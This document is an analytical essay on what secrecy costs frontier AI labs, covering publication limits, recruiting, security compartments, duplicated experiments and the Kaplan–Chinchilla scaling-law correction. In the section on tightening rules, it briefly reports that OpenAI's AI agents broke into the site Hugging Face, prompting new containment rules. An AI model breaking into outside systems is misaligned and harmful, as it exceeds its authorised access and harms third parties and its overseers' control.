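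### How publication rules tightened

OpenAI withdrew earlier than Google or Meta. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

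An embargo is a compromise in which the company probably gives up little. If competitors catch up within a few months, as the open-weight comparisons suggest, a six-month delay preserves most of the benefit of keeping the work from them, and researchers can still publish eventually. The researchers bear most of the risk, because another team may publish the same idea first and get the credit.

At Meta, the change affected the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had co-founded in 2013. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* (2025) reported that FAIR's papers now needed an extra review before publication, and that this bothered LeCun so much that he talked to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. Meta's spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing,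 according to heise's *FAIR*. In November 2025 LeCun told staff that he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He had also long doubted that language models could lead to human-level intelligence, so the publication rules were at most part of the reason he left.

OpenAI's more recent dispute was over economic research. WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that at least two employees left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who joined the AI evaluation organisation METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had left earlier,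 said in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. None of this research would have helped a rival train a better model, so OpenAI lost staff over secrecy that brought it little or no benefit from excluding rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over the findings that outside evaluators publish about them, because they worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Such control protects methods that an evaluator might see, but it may also make evaluation work less attractive to independent researchers.

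Public releases have become less informative too. Stanford HAI counts 80 notable models from 2025 whose developers did not release the training code, and four whose training code was open source. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

### Paying researchers not to publish

Bostrom's point that publishing lets researchers show their skill also applies to people who write open-source software in their free time. Jordan's contest results and blog post, for example, were public, so any employer could see what he had done, and he joined OpenAI.

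In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists about their job offers to estimate what the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. He compared offers made to the same person, because employers tend to offer the best scientists both more money and more freedom, which makes comparisons between different scientists misleading. He found that employers who allowed publication offered about 25% less.

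If the same discount applied in AI, a lab that let its junior researchers publish could pay them $262,500 a year instead of the $350,000 that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI and Anthropic. Preventing 1,000 such researchers from publishing would then cost $87.5 million a year, only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. A secret worth $54 million a month, as in the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, would cover that cost in less than two months.

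This estimate is rough because Stern studied biologists more than twenty years ago, and star AI researchers earn far more than $350,000. The discount is also an average, so a lab that offsets it with higher pay may still fail to attract the researchers who care most about publishing, some of whom may be the most original.

Other attractions seem to matter more at the moment. When people left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that some were getting "insane packages". Fortune also suggested that access to computing power might have been a significant factor. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that his employees were turning down $100 million from Meta, Fortune reported. Anthropic publishes a good deal about AI safety but little about how it trains its best models, so freedom to publish those methods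 can't have been what kept them there.

The same attractions draw academics. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies, where staff can use models months ahead of the public. Secrecy may help labs recruit in this respect, since some researchers will join a lab to learn what it hasn't published.

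*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the best data on whether publication rules drive people away, which come from the data company Zeki. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

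But current and former staff also gave other reasons, including pay at rival companies, low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products. The people who left did not generally go somewhere more open, either. Over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some prominent scientists founded their own companies instead, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Hurd says an unusually large number of DeepMind's more research-minded staff have done the same.

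Anthropic made 22 hires for each departure in 2025 and OpenAI made 5.7, but these ratios partly reflect how fast the companies are growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one doubles in size, it must hire 1,100 people, a ratio of 11. If the other grows by 10%, it hires 200, a ratio of 2, even though its staff are no more likely to leave. Still, a lab that had serious trouble recruiting because of its secrecy could not grow as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%.

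Labs can also publish selectively. Anthropic's safety papers give some of its researchers a public reputation without helping rivals much, and its fellowship programme trains outsiders through projects that they can usually publish. People who design training methods benefit less, but the company keeps some of the benefits of openness while hiding its most commercially valuable work.

### Could closed labs run short of ideas and people?

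Some critics think hiring figures miss a slower problem. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that American labs depend on universities for their best recruits, so a lead in closed models can hide a weakening supply of recruits. A researcher at a frontier lab told its writers that many of the exciting papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback were coming from China, and friends at Stanford agreed.

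The argument is roughly that students learn to build frontier models by studying good examples and working with people who have done it. American labs hide their methods and hire many of the professors who could teach these students, whereas Chinese labs publish more of their methods and release their models. Chinese students would therefore get better practice, and China would eventually have more people who can produce new ideas.

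Lambert saw some support for this when he visited Chinese labs. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that their culture seemed to be producing a very large supply of students and engineers who are excellent at building language models. But students also told him about a brain drain like the American one, in which many who had considered academic careers now plan to stay in industry. Even if China's labs publish openly, they may still draw teachers away from universities.

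If the argument were right, some of its effects might already be visible.

| Prediction | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Universities train fewer AI researchers | New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose from 362 in 2022 to 442 in 2024 | No |
| Fewer new PhDs stay in universities | The number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145 | No |
| Closed labs struggle to recruit | OpenAI and Anthropic grew very fast | No |
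| Companies produce less influential public research | Company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024 | Yes |
| Influential research moves to China | China's papers in the top 100 rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while America's fell from 64 to 46 | Yes |

The PhD figures from Stanford HAI are the clearest evidence against the claim that companies have already drained universities of researchers. The number of new PhDs going into industry rose only from 280 to 288, so almost all the growth went to academia. But most of these people began their doctorates well before the labs tightened their rules. A student who started in 2025 may not finish until about 2030, so any effect on graduates will take years to appear. The figures also don't measure whether new graduates know less about large-scale training than earlier ones did.

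The citation figures fit the argument better, but secrecy may not be the cause. America's share fell between 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, and China has been investing heavily in research for years. The fall in company papers may also exaggerate the withdrawal, because the count seems to leave out papers written jointly with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, more than the count gives for all companies combined. The data also end before DeepMind's and Meta's new rules.

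If closed labs run short of ideas, their models should eventually improve more slowly, and open Chinese labs should catch up and then overtake them. So far the best open-weight models remain a few months behind on general tests, and there is no clear sign that the gap is closing. But closed labs have far more compute, which could hide a decline in their ideas for some time.

Falling immigration may be a more urgent threat to the supply of skilled people. According to Stanford HAI, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, and the inflow fell by 80% in the most recent year. Two-thirds of the 2024 graduates of American master's programs in AI software fields were not US residents. Travel between the United States and China has also become harder since the pandemic, and Chinese companies and universities now offer researchers frontier work without going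 abroad (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). American labs would face these problems even if they published everything.

The evidence so far suggests that a single lab loses little when it stops publishing. It can compensate researchers for not publishing, and its secrecy barely reduces the total supply of public research. If more of the best ideas come from China's open labs, an American lab can read the papers the day they appear, but hiring the people who wrote them will be much harder.

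## What does secrecy cost inside a large AI company?

A lab that stops publishing can still let its staff talk freely to one another. Dividing staff into compartments creates internal friction (F), and AI research seems especially prone to it.

### Why AI work is hard to divide

Training a frontier model combines the work of at least four groups. One prepares the data, another designs the network, an infrastructure group writes the software that spreads the calculations over thousands of chips, and a post-training group turns the result into a useful product. Each group's best choice depends on what the others are doing. A network design that is efficient in theory may run slowly because it moves too much data between chips. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems works badly if the pretrained model almost never solves one, so the post-training group may need the data group to add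 more mathematical text.

Faults can also start in one group's work and show up in another's. If a model's errors suddenly increase during a training run, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a failing chip or a learning rate that is too high. An engineer who can see only the chip records can't tell which, and the company keeps paying for the chips while people look for the cause.

Workers at Oak Ridge could produce uranium without knowing its purpose because the designers at Los Alamos could specify the amount and purity of the metal they needed. Nobody can specify good training data so simply, because its value depends on the model and on the rest of the data.

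Some AI work does divide neatly. A programmer can speed up a standard calculation knowing only its inputs and required outputs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several places where a lab might draw boundaries. One is between general techniques and those specific to dangerous capabilities, which would probably hinder little work because few people need the dangerous material. Another is between network designs and data-processing methods, which would separate people who regularly need each other's results.

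Labs still have a strong reason to divide their staff, because they have become very large. OpenAI has roughly 4,500 employees, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, which The Information updated in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company planned to grow to about 8,000. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, put OpenAI at 770 and Anthropic at 300, probably in 2023. Many employees work in sales and other jobs outside research, but some of them could still see research secrets if a lab let everyone read everything.

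Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, an invented figure, and that people leak independently. If 100 people know the secret, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%. It rises to 63% with 1,000 people and 99% with 4,500. On these numbers, a lab that cut the group from 4,500 to 1,000 would still probably have a leak within the year. It would need much smaller groups to make a leak unlikely, and those cause the most friction.

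### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each intended to stop a stronger opponent than the one before. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. They don't estimate what the levels would cost, but they describe what each would require of staff.

| Level | Opponent | Examples of new measures | Effect on work |
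|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, informal limits on who sees sensitive research | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
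| 4 | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million and a state behind them | Isolated networks, approval by two people, travel rules | Likely to change how the company operates |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with up to $1 billion and a leading state behind them | One top compartment per person, government-style vetting, possibly living on site | Severe, with security ahead of convenience |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and many labs probably meet them already. The informal limits at level 2 may still feel like a change at a company where researchers are used to reading each other's work.

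At level 3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved people and its own confidentiality agreement. Software records what passes between compartments and flags unusual requests. Staff may not use their own laptops for research or plug in removable drives, and must lock away their notes when they leave their desks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this with what security-conscious defence contractors already do, so a company can work this way. But contractors often build to an agreed specification, while AI researchers may not know in advance whose results they will need.

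At level 4, a lab disconnects the systems that run its most sensitive methods from the internet and bans Wi-Fi in the buildings where people use those methods. Staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, and the company reviews their papers and social media profiles. People with the most access must take holidays, so that whoever covers for them might notice any misuse. Researchers who dislike these rules can work for a rival without them, so the lab may have to pay more to recruit.

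Developers at level 4 may not use AI coding assistants that send their code to an outside vendor. A frontier lab can follow this rule more easily than most companies because it can run its own model on its own machines. But an internal assistant with access to all the code could reveal one compartment's work to another, so the lab would have to restrict that assistant too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that insiders at frontier labs put the share of their code written by AI as high as 50% in February 2025. At a lab that relies on AI this heavily, limits on coding assistants would affect much of the daily work.

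Level 5 is much stricter. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and moving between them requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Staff can't do any sensitive work from home, and the company may require them to live at or next to the site. They must follow the rules even while repairing a failed system.

The nationality requirement may be the most burdensome part of level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab at this level would share certain insights only with people whom one government had cleared, and not routinely with foreign staff. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, though they give no figure. If they are right, an American lab at level 5 would have to replace many of its researchers or keep them away from its best methods.

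Level 5 also takes years to prepare, because the lab needs special buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers for different compartments. A training method may stay valuable for only a few months, so a lab can't wait until it has an important secret before building a site to protect it. It would have to pay for the site in advance and hope to have enough valuable secrets to justify the expense.

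When a company tightens its rules quickly, existing work may have to stop until it meets them. OpenAI had this problem in August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, and many other research jobs were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Those rules were meant to contain AI models, not to protect secrets, but a sudden move to level 4 could interrupt research in the same way.

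A lab can protect some things more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab could reasonably keep its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights. That would spare researchers most of the friction, because guarding a file on a server interferes much less with their conversations than restricting what they may discuss.

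### One question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company where one team has found a way to train models with much less compute. Dr Chen, on a different team, is deciding which training data to prioritise, so she needs to know how well the new method works with different mixtures of data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague posts the full method in a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
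| 1 | She reads the full method in the other team's files |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| 3 | The head of the other compartment approves a request, and a researcher there writes a summary that leaves out the method itself |
| 4 | Two people approve the request, and software tracks every document she bases on the summary |
| 5 | Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive |

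At level 5 Dr Chen doesn't even know who works in the other compartment, so she can't phone them with a follow-up question. If each exchange takes two weeks and she needs five before she can choose her data, she will wait ten weeks, more than half of a four-month lead over competitors. Those times are invented, but one research question often leads to another, so even modest delays can add up.

She also loses whatever the summary's writer didn't think to include. If she had read the full method, she might have noticed that one of its settings explained a strange result in her own experiments. Under the stricter rules, she wouldn't know to ask about it. Biopreparat's scientists had a similar difficulty when they didn't know which other institute had already solved their problem.

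The example also shows why a lab might accept the friction. A thief who breaks into Dr Chen's account gets only a summary at level 3, but with no protection gets the whole method, which in the example is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute.

### Experts agree that strong security is costly

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels on published literature and the views of twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. Before the workshop, the team asked participants to rate how feasible attacks were for each kind of opponent and how well each security measure would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict, and interviewed eight experts in more depth.

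The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential for defending against states.

Measures that would harm productivity and company culture were also very controversial. Supporters and critics of these measures generally agreed that companies needed security and that strong security had serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks, which depends heavily on how valuable a particular company's secrets are.

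The experts' agreement that the cost would be significant is of limited use to a lab, because one who expected research to slow by 5% and one who expected it to slow by 50% could both have chosen that word. The group was also mostly security specialists, with four participants who had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, and only one in AI research. AI researchers would face most of the friction and are probably better placed to judge it.

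### Paying for the same experiment twice

The cost of repeated experiments is easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. If all of that went on experiments, and internal secrecy caused 5% of it to be spent on repeats, the waste would be $225 million.

The 5% is only an illustration, but a simple model shows how a lab could get close to it. Suppose 6% of planned experiments would repeat something another researcher at the company has already tried, and that in an open lab people would notice and cancel them. If the lab were divided into five equal compartments, with the earlier results spread evenly among them, four-fifths of those results would be outside the compartment of the person planning the repeat, so 4.8% of planned experiments would be unnecessary. With two compartments, the figure would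 be 3%.

A sensible lab would do better than this by putting related projects in the same compartment, but it might still repeat many failures. A successful method usually ends up in shared software, where other teams can at least use it, while a failed one may be recorded only in a team's private notes. A lab has reason to hide its failures as well as its successes, because knowing what doesn't work can save a rival a lot of money.

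The dollar figure is uncertain for other reasons. Some of the $4.5 billion went on work other than experiments, so the waste could be smaller. But OpenAI's total compute budget has grown several-fold since 2024, so the same percentage would probably cost more now. Some repeated experiments are also useful, because a different result may reveal a mistake, but nobody will compare the results if neither team knows about the other.

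Even so, $225 million is large compared with the other costs of secrecy. It is more than two and a half times what it might cost each year to compensate 1,000 junior researchers for not publishing ($87.5 million). A secret worth $54 million a month would take more than four months to cover that sum by itself, although a lab could spread the cost over all its secrets.

Duplicated work is more expensive in AI than in mathematics because compute is scarce. If two mathematicians at GCHQ unknowingly spent a month on the same problem, the agency lost about a month of one person's time. A junior AI researcher on $350,000 a year costs about $29,000 a month. If that researcher repeats an experiment that uses 1,000 H100s for a week at $2 an hour each, the chips cost another $336,000, more than eleven times the researcher's monthly salary.

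The lab also loses the other work it could have done with those chips. If 5% of its experiments are repeats and it can't get more compute, a year of research takes about 19 days longer, roughly a sixth of a four-month lead. This assumes progress depends on the number of different experiments a lab can run, which may be too pessimistic if clever researchers can make the same progress with fewer.

Researchers at OpenAI already compete for resources. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cites ten current and former employees who described a shift from experimental work towards the models behind ChatGPT. The shift led some senior staff to leave. A team competing for computing time would have particular reason to resent wasting it on an experiment that a colleague had already done.

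A lab could reduce the waste by asking a few people to keep a register of all its experiments and warn teams about repeats. But those people would know more of the company's secrets than almost anyone else, and a spy would want to recruit them first.

### OpenAI's "tents"

OpenAI introduced strict compartments for some of its most important projects, a practice it calls tenting. Only approved staff could discuss the o1 reasoning model with its developers, according to The Decoder. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, adds that OpenAI used fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and cut some systems off from outside networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place compartments like these at level 3 and the fingerprint scans and isolated networks at level 4. Level 4 has many other requirements, so these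 measures alone don't show that OpenAI had reached it.

OpenAI was already improving its security in 2024 and sped up that work after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The company said the changes were part of a broader investment and not a response to any one incident.

The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, SiliconANGLE reports. One person told the Financial Times that "it got very tight – you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later gave more people access to only the specific things they needed. Some of the difficulty therefore came from restrictions that were too broad at first, and managers could reduce it. To do so, someone has to work out what each researcher needs and keep updating the list as projects change.

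It is hard to tell whether the tents were worth the trouble. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but news of the project had already leaked, and DeepSeek soon released its own. The tents may have delayed rivals by hiding the details, or OpenAI may have been first because it started earlier.

The value of secrecy also depends on what keeps a company ahead. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thinks OpenAI's main advantage is now the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. "The moat has shifted from research to user behaviour," she said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). If she is right, OpenAI has less to gain from hiding a training method and should be less willing to let secrecy slow its work.

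These accounts come from a few people, most of them unnamed, none of whom said how much the work slowed. The RAND experts also gave opinions, and neither they nor the Gladstone report compared a lab's research output before and after it tightened its rules. A lab could make a rough comparison from its own records, for example by counting repeated experiments or measuring how long researchers wait for access.

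### Speed against security

Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, looked at why labs had not adopted stronger security sooner. Over twelve months they interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. In earlier interviews, lab insiders had told them that executives at some top labs dismissed researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because Chinese spies were probably seeing everything it did.

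A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew about the risk of spying. He thought they expected no serious punishment for weak security, but did expect to lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race to build advanced AI. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about the report. Harris and Harris argue for urgent investment in secure AI facilities and set out how a government-backed project could work, so they have an interest in showing that private labs can't protect themselves. Most of the lab staff they quote are anonymous, and people worried about security may have been more willing to talk to them. Harris and Harris also say that most American frontier labs had improved their security somewhat since their previous report in 2024.

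If executives did reject stronger security, they may have expected it to slow research too much to be worthwhile. They may also have ignored harms to people outside the company. If a foreign government steals a training method and uses it for military purposes, the company loses some of its lead, but the whole country faces the military risk. A company that considers only its own losses will choose less security than its government would like, even if it correctly estimates how much security slows research.

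OpenAI's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well, since it tightened its rules faster once it had a strong commercial rival. A government that wanted labs to reach level 4 or 5 would probably have to require it or help to pay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures at these levels may be impossible without government help. The government could reduce a lab's protection costs (P) by paying for secure buildings and vetting staff, but researchers would still have to wait for answers from other compartments.

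## Can experiments replace outside criticism?

A lab that keeps its methods secret has fewer people to spot its mistakes, but that may not matter much if experiments can reveal them instead. A small test run will often expose a bad idea for training models within a day, whatever the researcher's manager thinks of it. But no test can show that a cipher is safe, and a flawed one may look sound for years until an outsider breaks it. By this argument, secret cryptography needed critics more than secret AI research does.

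The argument is probably right about most everyday choices in a lab. It is weaker for choices that nobody can afford to test at full scale, and one of the most expensive mistakes in AI research was such a choice.

### A rule that made models too big

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, its training data and its compute. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how best to spend a fixed compute budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

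C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If C is fixed, a lab that doubles the size of its model has to halve the text it trains on.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C<sup>0.73</sup>, where C is compute, and the best amount of data only as C<sup>0.27</sup>. This implies that a lab with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that size and data should both grow as roughly C<sup>0.50</sup> (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022).

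| Increase in compute | Kaplan's rule | Hoffmann's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Model 5.4 times larger, 1.9 times more data | Both 3.2 times larger |
| 100 times | Model 29 times larger, 3.5 times more data | Both 10 times larger |
| 1,000 times | Model 155 times larger, 6.5 times more data | Both 32 times larger |

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla got 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher got 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

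AI researchers ran a great many experiments in the 26 months between the two papers, but none publicly exposed the mistake. A training run doesn't show whether a different model would have been better for the same money. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with about twenty under Hoffmann's rule. It was still far better than anything before it, so its success gave OpenAI little reason to doubt the earlier rule.

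### What the mistake cost

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a developer following Kaplan's rule instead of Hoffmann's needed 1.75 times as much compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for one on the scale of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate for 2023 was 3.7 times, calculate that the multiple stays below ten across much of the range that developers now use. They caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

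The cost of Gopher's design is possible to work out from a formula that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted to DeepMind's results:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/D<sup>0.366</sup>

The 1.82 is unavoidable, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. For Gopher they are about 0.05 and 0.13, so its main problem was too little data. For Chinchilla they are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each. By the same formula, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss using half the compute.

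### Who knew first?

According to Buck and Anders, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. They may have worked it out themselves, which would be good evidence that a lab can correct its own mistakes by experiment. Kaplan and several of his co-authors had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic in 2021, so the people who made the error may have been among the first to find it.

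But staff at the two companies may instead have heard about the result from someone at DeepMind, in which case an outsider corrected them through gossip rather than a journal. Nobody has published when the companies found the mistake, either. The date matters because a lab that found it a month before DeepMind's paper would already have spent two years training models that were too large.

Either way, the companies that knew kept quiet, and DeepMind paid for its own 400 training runs. On the largest models, the secret was worth up to four times a rival's compute, until a competitor chose to publish it and it lost its value in a day.

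Publication did not make the correction quick, either. Anyone could read Kaplan's paper from the start, but the first public correction came from another rich company. Lack of compute only partly explains this. When university researchers later reproduced both rules, their largest compute budget was about 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or a little over a day on one H100. Someone with modest resources could probably have found the problem in 2020 if they had thought to look.

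### Correcting the correction

DeepMind's paper showed that Kaplan's rule was wrong but did not correctly explain why. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had erred by using the same schedule for short and long runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation and rejected it in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The team, from two universities and a German research centre, analysed more than 900 small training runs. They copied Kaplan's set-up, then changed one thing at a time and measured the exponent for model size after each change.

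| Change to Kaplan's method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the calculations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate starts low and rises | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run (DeepMind's explanation) | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and related settings for each model size, without lowering the rate during training | 0.50 |

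The warm-up shows how an experiment can mislead. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, so the smallest models had to train on more text than was ideal just to finish it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to rise more slowly with model size than it did.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error in Kaplan's rule to how his team counted parameters. The team left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small model and almost none of a big one. When Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's formula using Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. On this account, Kaplan's rule roughly fits small models and fails for large ones. Porian and colleagues, by contrast, trace much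 of the error to how Kaplan's team trained the small models.

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. It estimated the best ratio of training tokens to parameters in three ways, and the third implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They noticed that DeepMind's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the paper's lead authors then found the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

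Another outside check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), found that DeepMind's paper can be interpreted as giving any of three sets of parameter counts for its models, which differ by up to 15.2%. It reports that DeepMind's main result holds with all three.

More recent corrections could save developers some money. Many companies estimate the best model size by training models of several sizes with the same compute, plotting their losses and fitting a parabola to find the lowest point. The real curve is not quite a parabola, and the error grows if the sizes tested are not centred on the best one. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a chart Meta published for Llama 3. They estimate that it would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million. That dollar figure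 implies a chip about twice as fast as the one in Denain and Wu's estimates of training costs. At the slower speed, the waste would be about $2.8 million.

The formula itself may also be wrong for the largest models. It treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data as separate problems. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact, and that a formula with one extra exponent predicts losses 1.5 to 3 times more accurately. At the scale of frontier models, the two formulas recommend ratios of data to parameters that differ by up to a hundredfold, though this is extrapolated far beyond the paper's data, in which the largest model had 25 billion parameters. The team works at Meta, so companies as well as universities are still correcting this formula in public.

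### What is a correction worth?

A secretive lab that uses the public formula gets all these corrections without doing the work, but outsiders can't check a formula it keeps private. Besiroglu and Czech both worked from published charts, so a lab that publishes none can't expect others to find such errors for it.

OpenAI spent roughly $0.5 billion on final training runs in 2024. If a private formula had wasted 6.5% of that, the loss would have been about $30 million, much less than the estimated cost of a modest amount of duplicated research. If the company had instead made a mistake as large as Kaplan's and used 3.7 times the compute it needed, it would have wasted about $365 million. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that most of the value of outside criticism comes from catching a few large mistakes, so a lab that judges by an ordinary year may conclude that it needs no critics.

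### Two mistakes from 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 problems. Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The timing suggests that publication helped expose the errors, since OpenAI had the manuscripts before it posted them. An outside mathematician may have spotted the problem, but OpenAI's staff could also have kept checking after the release. Three out of 722 is a low rate, though one day is not long enough to find every mistake in so many papers.

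Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI said results without formal proofs might contain errors. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language that a computer can check. A lab with a formal proof hardly needs outside critics to check the logic, so it can keep the work secret without giving up much certainty. It still needs a careful reader to check an ordinary written proof.

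In the other case, from November 2026, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. Here an outsider clearly did find the problem, but only because Anthropic had given METR access to internal data.

Anthropic's staff had at least as much information as METR, but they had no simple test that would settle the matter, because estimating acceleration means weighing many kinds of evidence. A company may also be slow to reach a conclusion that brings it more scrutiny. Kantrowitz thought secret organisations were especially bad at correcting errors of this sort.

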